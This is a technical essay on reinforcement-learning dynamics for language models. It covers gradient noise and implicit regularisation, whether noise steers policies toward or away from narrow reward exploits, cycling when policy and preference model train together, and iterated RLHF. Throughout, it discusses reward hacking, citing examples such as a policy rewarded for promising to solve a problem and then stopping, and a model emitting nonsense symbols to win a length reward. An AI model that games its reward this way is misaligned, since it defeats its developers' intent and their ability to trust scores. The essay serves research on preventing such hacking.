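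The target also need not be the optimum of the original loss. If every smoothed slope led to an exploit, the same theorem would guarantee that training ends near it.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe gradient noise as both helpful and harmful. On a spiky one-dimensional function, descent without noise stopped in various dips, and too much noise made the runs wander at random. A moderate amount brought them to within about 1.5 of the optimum, and restarting from there with less noise brought them closer. They also trained image classifiers and checked whether the slope pointed toward the parameters where each run eventually finished. For two types of network, ResNet and DenseNet, it did almost throughout training, including at random points up to 0.5 from the run's path, about the length of the longest step. A third type, VGG, did not show the pattern. These networks learned from fixed labels,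 so the tests did not cover a policy that learns to exploit errors in its own reward.

### The penalty from finite steps

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compare a step of gradient descent with a continuous slide down the same loss E. Over a time h, the slide moves the parameters by

−h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term appears because the slope changes along the way, and a single step of size h lacks it. Now let the parameters slide down a modified loss instead:

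E + (h/4) · ‖∇E‖²

The gradient of ‖∇E‖² is 2H∇E, so the added penalty contributes −(h²/2)H∇E over time h and cancels the second term. Gradient descent therefore follows the modified loss more closely than the original one, with an error per step of order h³ instead of h². For example, with E = ½θ² and h = 0.2, one step multiplies θ by 0.8. Following the gradient continuously for the same time multiplies θ by 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the modified one.

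For a policy that maximises J, the modified objective is J − (h/4)‖∇J‖². In Barrett and Dherin's experiments with image classifiers, higher learning rates led to flatter solutions that better withstood changes to the parameters. But the penalty depends only on the slope at the current point, not on an average over nearby points, so it can't reflect a better region on the far side of a dip. At the top of any peak, the slope and the penalty are both zero, so a policy on top of an exploit's peak would stay there. Barrett and Dherin note that the effect does not help gradient descent escape from local minima.

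The proof needs a smooth loss, a moderate step size and gradients from the full dataset. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) recovers the term numerically under the same conditions. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to minibatches. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), which also covers two-player games, gives a version in which each minibatch has its own penalty of h/4 times the squared length of its gradient. The average of these squared lengths is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradients, so the penalty also falls on regions where gradients differ between minibatches.

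If this penalty carries over to policy gradients, it is zero when a policy always writes the same answer to each prompt, because the gradient and the error from sampling answers both vanish. This is true whether the answer is excellent or an exploit, so flatness in the parameters is a poor sign of quality once a policy is nearly deterministic. Language-model training also usually uses Adam, which required a separate analysis in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), so developers shouldn't apply the h/4 formula directly. They can add an explicit gradient penalty, but that is a different method with its own drawbacks.

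### Averaging over actions in control tasks

Output averaging is easiest to analyse when the outputs are continuous. A robot's policy often chooses a force by computing a mean μ and adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, study what such a policy climbs. Let Q(a) be the total future reward after action a in a given state. The policy's objective in that state is

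u(μ, σ²) = average of Q(μ + σε), with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

They prove that u solves the heat equation, with σ² in place of time:

∂u/∂(σ²) = ½ · ∂²u/∂μ²

The same equation describes how heat spreads along a rod. Sharp differences in temperature fade quickly and broad ones slowly. In particular, averaging shrinks a wave cos(kμ) by a factor of exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, a ripple that repeats every 1 unit keeps only 0.7% of its height, while one that repeats every 10 units keeps 95%. (The paper prints the factor as exp(−k²t), but its own heat equation, with t = σ², gives the extra half.)

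Even if Q is fractal, as it can be in chaotic systems, u is smooth for any σ above zero. The policy can also estimate the slope of u from rewards alone. Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*, derive the formula for any function f:

slope of the averaged f at x = average of ε · (f(x + σε) − f(x)) / σ

Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems*, show that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, uses this kind of estimate. In one of their examples, a robot pushes a cube upward too weakly to lift it. Pushing slightly harder doesn't change the reward, so the slope is zero. Suppose lifting takes a force of 10 and the robot applies 8. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the force, about 2% of attempts lift the cube,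 and the average reward rises as the robot pushes harder. But the noise also slightly changes the problem being solved, so Le Lidec and colleagues reduce it toward zero during optimisation to recover the original problem.

None of this guarantees a good final policy. The heat equation applies to a single state with Q held fixed, and Wang and colleagues point out that gradients from different states can cancel. Jordana and colleagues know of no proof that Gaussian smoothing finds the global optimum, though they conjecture that such a proof may exist.

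#### How much noise worked

Wang and colleagues tested four noise levels on a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, which had to learn to stand. Training succeeded with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5 and failed with σ = 0.005 and σ = 5. They attribute the failure at 0.005 to the landscape remaining nearly as rough as it is without noise, and the failure at 5 to averaging over so wide a range that the solution disappears. The failure at 0.005 may also have another cause. The formula above divides differences in reward by σ, so random variation in the rewards affects the estimate more when σ is small.

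Wang and colleagues also trained a planar quadrotor, an aircraft that flips over unless its two rotors push almost equally. They started from the optimal policy, with σ = 0.1, but performance collapsed after the first round of training and never recovered. They conclude that the optimum is a spike so narrow that output averaging erases it. The run shows that the spike is narrow, since each update moved the parameters by only 0.001. However, the code rescaled every gradient to a fixed length, which would push a policy off any optimum, however smooth. They also tried only one noise level, so the experiment doesn't show that less noise would have kept the policy in place.

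In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of the landscape separately from errors in the gradient. They computed every gradient exactly in a small grid world with a modest reward in one corner and a larger one in another. About 25% of random starting points still led to the modest reward. When they added an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness in the policy's choices, and reduced it over time, none of the starting points did. Because the gradients were exact, minibatch noise can't explain the improvement.

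On the hopper and a two-legged walker, noisier policies learned faster. Their final rewards were 2 to 8 times those of policies trained with σ = 0.1, even though the researchers switched the noise off for evaluation. The best learning rate with σ = 1 was ten times the best with σ = 0.1, because the curvature varied less along the optimization path. At one poor solution for the hopper, the noise-free landscape curved downward in 84% of the directions tested. With σ = 1, hardly any measurable curvature remained there, and the reward rose steadily along a straight line from that solution to a much better policy.

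On a third robot, HalfCheetah, noise made little difference to the landscape or the final reward. Ahmed and colleagues found this surprising because the tasks have such similar mechanics. If the benefit of noise varies this much within one simulator, robot control results are a weak guide to how much noise a language model needs.

### A hill and a spike

A small example shows how the amount of noise decides which peak wins. Suppose a single number describes the policy, and the reward landscape has two bell-shaped peaks. The hill has height 1 and width 1, and the spike has height 3 and width 0.05, where width means the standard deviation of the bell shape. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes each peak lower and wider:

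new height = height × width / √(width² + σ²)

new width = √(width² + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the hill has a height of 0.89 and the spike 0.30, so the best policy is on the hill. With σ = 0.1, the hill has a height of 0.995 and the spike 1.34, so the best policy is on the spike. The heights are equal at σ ≈ 0.143.

Training does not always find the best policy. For example, the spike might be 3 units from the top of the hill, with a policy starting 0.3 units from the spike, on the side facing the hill.

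| σ | Height of hill | Height of spike | Peak that the policy climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Hill |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.34 | Spike |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.30 | Spike |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | Hill |

A little noise can make a narrow exploit easier to find. Without noise, the spike has practically no slope at that distance, so the policy climbs the hill. With σ = 0.1, the spike is more than twice as wide and its slope outweighs the hill's, so the policy climbs the spike instead. With σ = 0.5, the policy still ends up on the spike, even though the hill is now higher. The spike stops being a separate peak only at larger values of σ.

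The formula applies once for each direction in which a peak is narrow and the policy is noisy. If each peak is as wide in a second direction as in the first, the two peaks are already equal at σ ≈ 0.071. So very little noise can erase a feature that is narrow in many directions.

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) gives a general limit on the distortion, which is the typical size of the noise times the steepest slope. With σ = 0.1, the hill can lose at most 0.05 and the spike at most 2.9, while the actual losses are 0.005 and 1.66. The limit ensures that gentle landscapes lose little, but it barely constrains the loss on spikes.

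### If the spike is an exploit, and if it is the right answer

If the spike is an exploit, noise well above 0.143 protects against it by making the hill more rewarding than the spike, but only while the noise lasts. As the noise fades, a policy already on top of the hill stays there, because at σ = 0.1 its samples would have to land 30 standard deviations away to hit the spike. A policy on the lowered, widened spike also stays where it is, and its proxy reward climbs from 0.3 toward 3 as σ falls.

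If the spike is the right answer, then with the same numbers, noise makes a mediocre policy on the hill look better than the correct one. Wang and colleagues believe this happened with the quadrotor. The training curve can't show whether the spike is a correct answer or an exploit, because reward rises and randomness falls as the policy becomes precise about either one.

A similar trade-off exists for text, although text has no σ. Suppose a precise 100-token answer scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise, while a vague answer scores 0.5 however the policy words it. If the policy gets each token wrong 1% of the time, aiming for the precise answer averages 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is worse than the vague answer. With an error rate of 0.1%, the precise answer averages about 0.90. The two are equal at an error rate of about 0.7%. Sampling noise discourages the precise text whether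 it is a correct proof or a string of tokens that fools the preference model.

This error rate can fall during training because updates make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable, whereas σ was fixed in the robot experiments. Many known exploits also don't need precise wording. Tiwari and colleagues' policy earned reward for outputting a promise to solve a problem and then stopping, and many other wordings of that promise could have earned it too.

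### A broad hill in the wrong place

Noise makes things worse when the error in the proxy reward is broad. Suppose the true optimum is a hill of height 1 and width 1, and a false optimum is a hill of height 0.9 and width 2. Noise with σ above about 0.58 makes the false hill the higher one. At σ = 1, the false hill has height 0.80 and the true hill 0.71. A preference for longer answers is probably an error of this kind, because almost any way of lengthening an answer gains some reward.

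Some methods train language models without labels by sampling several answers to a question and rewarding those that agree with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on such a reward leads the policy to always give its most probable answer, right or wrong. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. In a vote among five samples, the right answer wins about 32% of the time, so noise sends roughly a third of the updates in the right direction, but the rest outweigh them. With 64 samples, the right answer wins only about 4% of the time. Smaller, noisier votes therefore slow the drift toward the wrong answer but do not reverse it.

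*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards computed from the model's own output probabilities. With a reward based on token entropy, training collapsed to short answers at every sampling temperature the researchers tried. A KL penalty did not prevent collapse or improve final accuracy, but it changed the collapse from maximum-length answers to short ones. In two settings, accuracy on a coding benchmark peaked at about 15% and then fell to about 13%. More randomness could not help much here because the exploit was too broad a target for the policy to miss.

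### Training tends to remove the noise

For fixed scores, no policy can do better than one that always writes the highest-scoring answer. Maximising the proxy reward alone therefore pushes a policy toward determinism. Similarly, Wang and colleagues prove that in any one state, a Gaussian policy with σ above zero is never at a strict local maximum if training can also adjust σ. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes the objective and can keep some randomness in the optimal policy.

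Language models often lose entropy quickly. Researchers usually measure entropy as the randomness of the model's choice of each token, averaged over sampled text. *What Broke & Why* describes a typical collapse in which entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the answers become identical. Over a 100-token answer, an entropy of 0.4 per token is equivalent to a choice among more than 10¹⁷ equally likely answers, and 0.05 to a choice among about 150. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) points out that losing entropy also makes it harder to find correct solutions that the policy does not already produce.

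Minibatch noise shrinks along with output averaging, so a developer who counts on this randomness to keep the policy off a narrow exploit loses both at about the same time. If every sampled answer to a prompt is the same, the scores are usually the same too, and the sampling error in the gradient vanishes.

The reward is not the only cause of entropy collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the clipping rule that limits each update in PPO and GRPO also affects entropy. Clipping updates that make answers more likely lowers entropy, and clipping updates that make answers less likely raises it. Developers can therefore slow the collapse by adjusting the two limits, without changing the reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance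 can keep improving without a loss of entropy. It also found that more severe collapse went with worse calibration, meaning that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well.

Preserving entropy is a disadvantage when the right answer occupies a narrow peak. Ahmed and colleagues' schedule, which uses more randomness early and less later, is a reasonable compromise if broad peaks are usually good ones. That assumption fails for preference models with a strong bias toward length or a confident tone. A policy trained against such a model may settle in the biased region while noise is high, then refine its behavior there as noise falls.

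### Noise in the weights of a language model

The formula for the expected score and the one-step algebra for SGD apply unchanged to language models. The heat equation does not, because it needs outputs with measurable distances between them, whereas two answers can differ by one word and have very different probabilities. Treating a language model's entropy as its σ is therefore an analogy, and the control experiments do not show which level of entropy would be best.

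Evolution strategies fit the theory better because they add Gaussian noise to the model's weights, which are continuous. Cho and Han explain that the method optimises the average reward over nearby weights, which is smooth even when the reward itself jumps. But this guarantee of smoothness has little practical use. The bound on the curvature is 2/σ², or two million for σ = 0.001, which would normally call for step sizes of about 0.0000005. Training works with steps hundreds or thousands of times larger.

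In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared evolution strategies, which add noise to the weights, with ordinary policy-gradient training on a reward that is easy to hack. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give short answers and scored only the length. With GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01, the model learned in some runs to write a few nonsensical symbols. Larger coefficients prevented this. Evolution strategies with σ = 0.001 or 0.0015 and no KL penalty earned similar rewards without hacking in any run.

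The researchers suggest that when a policy hacks the reward, nearby policies in weight space usually score poorly, so averaging over them removes the hack's advantage. Sampling tokens at random, by contrast, gives a policy many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward. They say there is no direct evidence for this explanation yet. Another explanation might be that evolution strategies moved the model less. With σ = 0.001, the KL divergence was 0.27, against 0.86 to 1.59 for the GRPO runs that did not hack. But with σ = 0.0015 it was 0.81, close to the lower end of that range, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

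GRPO also has minibatch noise, but it covers a much smaller region than the deliberate noise. The learning rate in these runs was 0.000005, and Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. That is 200 times smaller than the deliberate noise of 0.001. Minibatch noise may therefore do very little in a run like this, whatever it does for large image classifiers trained with a learning rate of 0.1.

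A simple test of Qiu and colleagues' explanation would be to add the same random noise to the weights of a GRPO policy that hacks the reward and one that does not, and compare how fast their proxy rewards fall. If the hacking policy's reward falls much faster, its exploit is narrow and weight noise should help. If both fall at the same rate, the exploit is as broad as honest behaviour, and averaging over weights would not favour the honest policy.

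## Why gradient steps by two learners can cycle or diverge

Noise and smoothing change where a single learner ends up on a fixed landscape. When the preference model learns in the same run, each model's step changes the other's objective. The two can circle a solution or move steadily away from it, even if every gradient is exact and neither landscape has bumps. The risk is greatest when the two objectives are opposed, as in the discriminator game and the pessimistic form.

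### A game with two parameters

Suppose a preference model scores answers only by length, giving w points per unit. Let θ be the average length of the policy's answers minus that of an expert's. In the discriminator game, the policy's score minus the expert's is

J = θw

The policy raises J and the preference model lowers it. At the equilibrium, θ = 0 and w = 0, so the policy's answers are as long as the expert's and length earns nothing. If both models take gradient steps of size h at the same time, then

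new θ = θ + h·w

new w = w − h·θ

Squaring and adding these gives (1 + h²)(θ² + w²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²), wherever the models start. With h = 0.1 the factor is 1.005, so the distance grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the divergence but do not stop it. With h = 0.01, the models need 10,000 steps to cover the same training time, and the distance still grows by 65%.

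Two learners that descend the same function cannot return to an earlier state, because the function's value falls as they move. In this game, infinitely small steps trace a circle, so the models keep returning to earlier states and cannot be descending any single function. When both updates come from one function, raising w changes θ's update exactly as much as raising θ changes w's, which rules out rotation. Here the two effects are +h and −h. These cross-effects are opposite in every zero-sum game, which causes the rotation.

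Suppose training starts with θ = 0 and w = 1. Longer answers score higher, so the policy writes longer answers, and the preference model reduces the reward for length. When w reaches zero, the answers are at their longest, so the updates keep pushing w down, and longer answers start to score lower. The policy then shortens its answers until they are too terse, and the preference model begins to reward length again. With h = 0.1, a full cycle takes about 63 steps and is about 37% wider than the one before.

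Suppose instead that people don't care about length, and the preference model fits accurate labels by minimising its squared error on the policy's answers. Then w falls at a rate of wθ², which approaches zero as w does. From the same start, small steps bring w to zero without making it negative, so there is no cycle. The answers stop growing when they are 1.44 units too long, and without a KL penalty nothing shortens them again.

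### Changing the update rule

In the min-max version, the order and timing of the updates determine whether the models converge. The table assumes h = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

| Update rule | Gradients used | Factor per step | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Both at the current point | 1.005 | About 145 |
| Alternating | The second model responds to the first one's new value | 1 on average | Within about 5% of 1 |
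| Extragradient | Both at a trial point one step ahead | 0.995 | About 0.007 |
| Optimistic | As extragradient, but the trial step reuses the previous gradients | About 0.995 | About 0.006 |

Extragradient takes a trial step with both models, computes the gradients there, then applies them from the original point. Since the models are moving around a circle, the gradients at the trial point tilt inward, which more than offsets the outward drift. Each update requires two gradient calculations, compared with one for the optimistic method, and for a language model that means sampling and scoring answers twice.

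Alternating updates never converge in this game, but the average of their iterates does. Each update changes w by −h times the policy's current θ. Because w stays bounded, the sum of the θ values does too, so their average approaches zero. After 1,000 steps the average is within about 0.02 of zero, even if no single checkpoint is that close. To use this average with language models, developers would have to keep many checkpoints and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the networks' weights instead would not carry the same guarantee.

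### What a KL penalty repairs

For small changes, a KL penalty grows roughly with the square of the policy's distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy already writes answers of the expert's length, a penalty of strength κ is about ½κθ². The policy's step becomes θ + h(w − κθ), and simultaneous updates multiply the distance from equilibrium by about √(1 − hκ + h²) per step, as long as κ is below 2. With h = 0.1, the models converge if κ is 0.2, keep cycling if it is 0.1, and diverge if it is 0.05, even though infinitely small steps would converge in that last case.

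The penalty acts only on the policy, yet it damps both models, because the rotation keeps turning errors in w into errors in θ. But it leaves several problems on the preference model's side:

- If the reference policy's answers are one unit shorter than the expert's, the equilibrium is θ = 0 and w = κ. The preference model has to keep rewarding length to offset the penalty, so its final scores contain a bias that people never expressed.
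- If the policy and the expert do not differ on some feature, this game gives no gradient for the feature's weight. A wrong weight can remain there until the policy changes.
- The preference model's own updates may amplify its errors. If they add h·a·w to w at each step, small steps converge only when κ lies between a and 1/a. With a = 0.5, a penalty of 3 is too strong, because it holds the policy so close to the reference that θ hardly responds to the error in w.

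Regularising the preference model constrains these weights directly. In the pessimistic form, the Bradley-Terry loss also partly constrains them, but only for features that differ between the responses in a recorded comparison.

### Which GANs converge

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses almost the same game. The generator produces a single point θ, the real data are a single point at zero, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. As in the game above, neither simultaneous nor alternating updates converge. Wasserstein GANs, which limit the discriminator's slope, also fail to converge when the number of discriminator updates per generator update is fixed. So do two other GAN variants, WGAN-GP and DRAGAN.

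A penalty that pulls the discriminator's slope toward zero does give convergence. In this example the penalty is ½γψ², where ψ is the slope, so it mirrors the KL penalty above. Adding Gaussian noise to the real and generated data also gives convergence, as does consensus optimisation, in which both players are trained to shrink both gradients.

Mescheder and colleagues extend the result for slope penalties to general GANs. Their theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and that training starts near an equilibrium and uses small learning rates. It doesn't show that training will get near an equilibrium. In their image experiments, training without regularisation quickly collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while training with the penalty stayed stable at resolutions up to 1024 × 1024. But other researchers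 had used WGAN-GP successfully despite its failure in the small example, so a method can be useful without this guarantee.

These penalties use the slope with respect to the image's pixels. Text has no direct equivalent, and the theorem does not cover substitutes such as weight decay. The result for noisy data may carry over more naturally, because answers already vary in length. If the preference model has a logistic loss, any credit for length makes it confidently wrong about some pairs. This raises the loss on those pairs by more than it lowers the loss on the others, so training pulls w toward zero. Part of this damping comes from variation among the policy's own answers and disappears when the policy becomes deterministic.

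### Gradient noise and finite steps

Minibatch noise affects only the estimates of the game's gradients, while noise in the data changes the game itself. When a single learner is near a minimum, a gradient step usually points roughly toward it, so a moderately wrong step still makes progress, and noise can even carry the learner past narrow dips. In the game θw, the exact gradient step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. It has no component toward the equilibrium to offset the errors, which on average move the two learners farther away.

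Minibatches can even make extragradient diverge. Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, prove this with many copies of the game θw, one for each data point. They draw separate minibatches for the trial step and the real one. A copy that is in both minibatches gets the full correction, and its squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.9901 when h = 0.1. A copy that is only in the second gets an ordinary simultaneous step, and its squared distance grows by 1.01. If each minibatch contains a share p of the data, the expected squared distance changes per step by a factor of

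1 + p·h²·(1 − 2p) + p²·h⁴

This is above 1 whenever a minibatch holds at most half the data. With p = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the typical distance grows about 55-fold in 10,000 steps, while full-batch extragradient converges. Using the same minibatch for both steps would restore convergence in this example. The proof also requires unbounded parameters, because the noise grows with the distance. If the parameters were bounded, the average over the run would converge.

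Chavdarova and colleagues instead reduce the noise by occasionally computing the full gradient and using it to correct the minibatch estimates. With deep image generators, ordinary stochastic extragradient with Adam collapsed in every run, while the corrected method never collapsed. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary method's best score before collapsing was 18.65, better than the corrected method's 23.56 (lower is better). Switching to the corrected method just before the collapse gave the best result, 16.77. They also cite evidence that larger batches help GANs far more than they help single networks. This suggests testing larger batches in co-training before assuming that gradient noise will help as it can with one learner.

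Finite steps have a different effect in games too. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, show that in a zero-sum game with simultaneous updates, each player's effective loss contains the same gradient penalty as a single learner's and a second term with the opposite sign:

(h/4) · ‖own gradient‖² − (h/4) · ‖opponent's gradient‖²

Each player therefore drifts toward places where its opponent's gradient is larger. In the game θw, the preference model's gradient is θ, so the policy drifts toward larger |θ|, and the preference model likewise drifts toward larger |w|. The drift adds (h/2)θ to the policy's motion and (h/2)w to the preference model's. These terms push the players outward by a fraction h²/2 per step, which accounts for the factor of 1.005. This drift can make a stable equilibrium unstable, as it did above with κ = 0.05.

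In image GANs trained with plain SGD, Rosca and colleagues found that simultaneous updates did much worse than alternating ones. With a penalty that cancelled the harmful term, simultaneous training matched Adam's best score, though more slowly. But when they changed the generator's loss so that the game was no longer zero-sum, the order of updates made little difference. Their analysis also assumes small steps and leaves out momentum and minibatch noise, so it doesn't give a general rule for ordinary preference-model retraining, which is not zero-sum either.

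### No general guarantee

Researchers have looked for an update rule that reliably solves min-max problems when neither player's objective has a simple shape. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that this is hard even when the goal is only an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by a small move. Gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a smooth function in a number of steps proportional to L/ε, where L is the function's largest curvature and ε the permitted error. But any method that relies on function values and gradients can need a number of evaluations exponential in the number of parameters to find an approximate local equilibrium.

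When one player minimises a function and the other maximises it, the value goes up and down, and a long series of improving moves can rotate the players back to where they began. The value at a point is therefore a poor measure of their progress. It would be a good measure if both players were minimising the function, because every improving move would then lower it.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Their proof needs linked constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Under such constraints, even a bilinear objective like θw can be hard, according to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024). A policy and a preference model usually have no such link, and for several years it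 was unclear whether the problem was easier without one. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each parameter only has to stay between 0 and 1.

These results rule out an efficient method that works for every smooth min-max problem, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. They are worst-case results about specially constructed functions, so they don't imply that any particular run will fail.

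Training can also settle into a pattern that solves nothing. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the two-parameter game:

xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴)

where x minimises and y maximises. The extra term pushes the players outward near the centre and inward far from it, so they end up on a cycle with a radius of about 1.15. At no point on this cycle are both gradients zero. Extragradient, which solves the exact game xy, gets trapped there, and so do simultaneous, alternating and optimistic updates. In another example a good, stable solution exists, but an unstable cycle around it repels nearly every path that approaches from outside.

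The theorems of Hsieh and colleagues assume that the steps shrink toward zero on a suitable schedule and that the gradient noise has zero mean and bounded variance. Experiments with constant steps gave similar results, and Adam failed on both examples. Averaging over the run did not help either, because the average could converge to a point that was not a solution. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large GANs, but their examples show that a method's success on θw is weak evidence that it will work on neural networks, and that a run that settles down may not have found a solution.

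### Self-play with language models

The closest evidence from language models comes from Nash learning, in which two policies compete under a fixed preference rule. Because only the policies learn, these experiments test whether competing policies converge, but not whether a policy and a preference model converge when trained together.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a game of three answers in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy chooses a and c with probability 4/11 each and b with probability 3/11, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time. Three existing methods, iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO, cycled and moved away from this policy. A fourth, INPO, adds a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy. It converged to the equilibrium of the penalised game, but that equilibrium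 does not guarantee a 50% win rate against every opponent.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off behind this result. With a penalty of strength α and a learning rate η, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step, provided that η is at most α/L², where L measures how quickly the game's gradients change. If L is 1 and η is at its maximum, removing 99% of the divergence takes about 460 steps with α = 0.1 but only 21 with α = 0.5. The stronger penalty also moves the solution further from the original equilibrium.

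Both methods avoid this by repeatedly solving the penalised game and making the solution the new reference policy. In the game θw, suppose each player is penalised by half its squared distance from a reference value. Solving this penalised game leaves the players at 71% of their original distance from equilibrium, and they would stay there if the references were fixed. Updating the references after each solution reduces the distance to about 3% after ten rounds.

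Both papers prove last-iterate convergence, meaning the final policy approaches the equilibrium of the original game, so developers don't need to average over checkpoints. *COMAL* assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the answers that the initial policy can produce. It doesn't need to solve each penalised game exactly, as long as it makes enough progress towards the solution. However, the proofs treat a policy as a freely adjustable list of probabilities, not as a neural network trained on samples.

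Wang, Ma and colleagues update the reference on a fixed schedule because it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the penalised equilibrium. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, for safety. Over three rounds, the harmfulness score that a separate model gave its answers fell from 6.37 to −11.38 on one set of prompts. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered the score only to −4.18, and keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results. Gains in general ability were much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average benchmark score rose from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

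Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran 18 rounds with another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a mixture of two preference models as the fixed rule. Iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply from the seventh round when their KL penalties were small. Larger penalties kept them stable but limited their gains. *COMAL* kept improving and won at least 60% of comparisons against each of the other methods, including their best checkpoints.

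The rival methods may have failed for reasons other than cycling. The researchers suggest that the Llama model's extensive earlier training made it delicate to train further. They also raised *COMAL*'s penalty 50-fold after the sixth round but kept one setting for each rival, so some of the advantage may come from the schedule. The comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is better controlled because all the methods used the same setting. None of them collapsed, and *COMAL* won about 57% of comparisons with iterative IPO and 58% with INPO.

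The judge in these comparisons was the same preference rule that the policies were trained on, so an exploit of that rule would also count as a win. With GPT-4 as the judge, *COMAL*'s advantage over iterative IPO largely disappeared. The Llama version scored higher than iterative IPO on one benchmark (53.5 against 50.6) and lower on another (41.3 against 43.8), and the Qwen version scored slightly lower on both.

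## Choosing when and how to retrain the preference model

Even when the policy and the preference model train stably together, the policy can settle on an exploit if the preference model keeps rewarding it. Correcting the preference model takes new training data, so developers have to decide whether to retrain it, which answers to add to the data, and how far the policy may move between updates.

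### Freezing or retraining

Early evidence for retraining comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play simple video games from people's comparisons of short clips. When they collected all the comparisons in advance, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, an agent could learn to avoid losing points without learning to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent is learning.

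However, their agents had no KL penalty to keep them near sensible behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues later trained each of their summarising policies against a frozen preference model, and light optimisation improved the summaries. Freezing the preference model can therefore work for a short run that stays close to the reference policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what retraining adds when the policy moves further. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter preference model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy could move a long way.

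In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the gains came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

One variant trained each preference model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. It did much better in the fourth round than in the first with the same amount of data, so the improvement must have come from using the newer policy's answers. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200. A third variant used a fixed-size sample from all rounds and only slightly outperformed the latest data alone. The advantage of pooling therefore probably comes mostly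 from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and less from including answers from several policies.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the preference models from different rounds. Averaging their scores or their weights was no better than using the latest model. With preference models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. But an ensemble has to run every model on every answer during policy training, while pooling only lengthens the preference model's training. With a handful of rounds, pooling is the simpler choice.

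The policy's starting point mattered at least as much. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model gave the most reliable results. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They had lost much of their entropy, so a better preference model had few different answers to compare. Policies that started partway between the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily, but runs that had overoptimised badly could not recover this way.

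Restarting discards good changes along with bad ones. Developers who can't accept that loss should at least return to a checkpoint from before the decline. The exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger systems, since these models were tiny and the gold model never gave inconsistent labels.

### Which answers to compare

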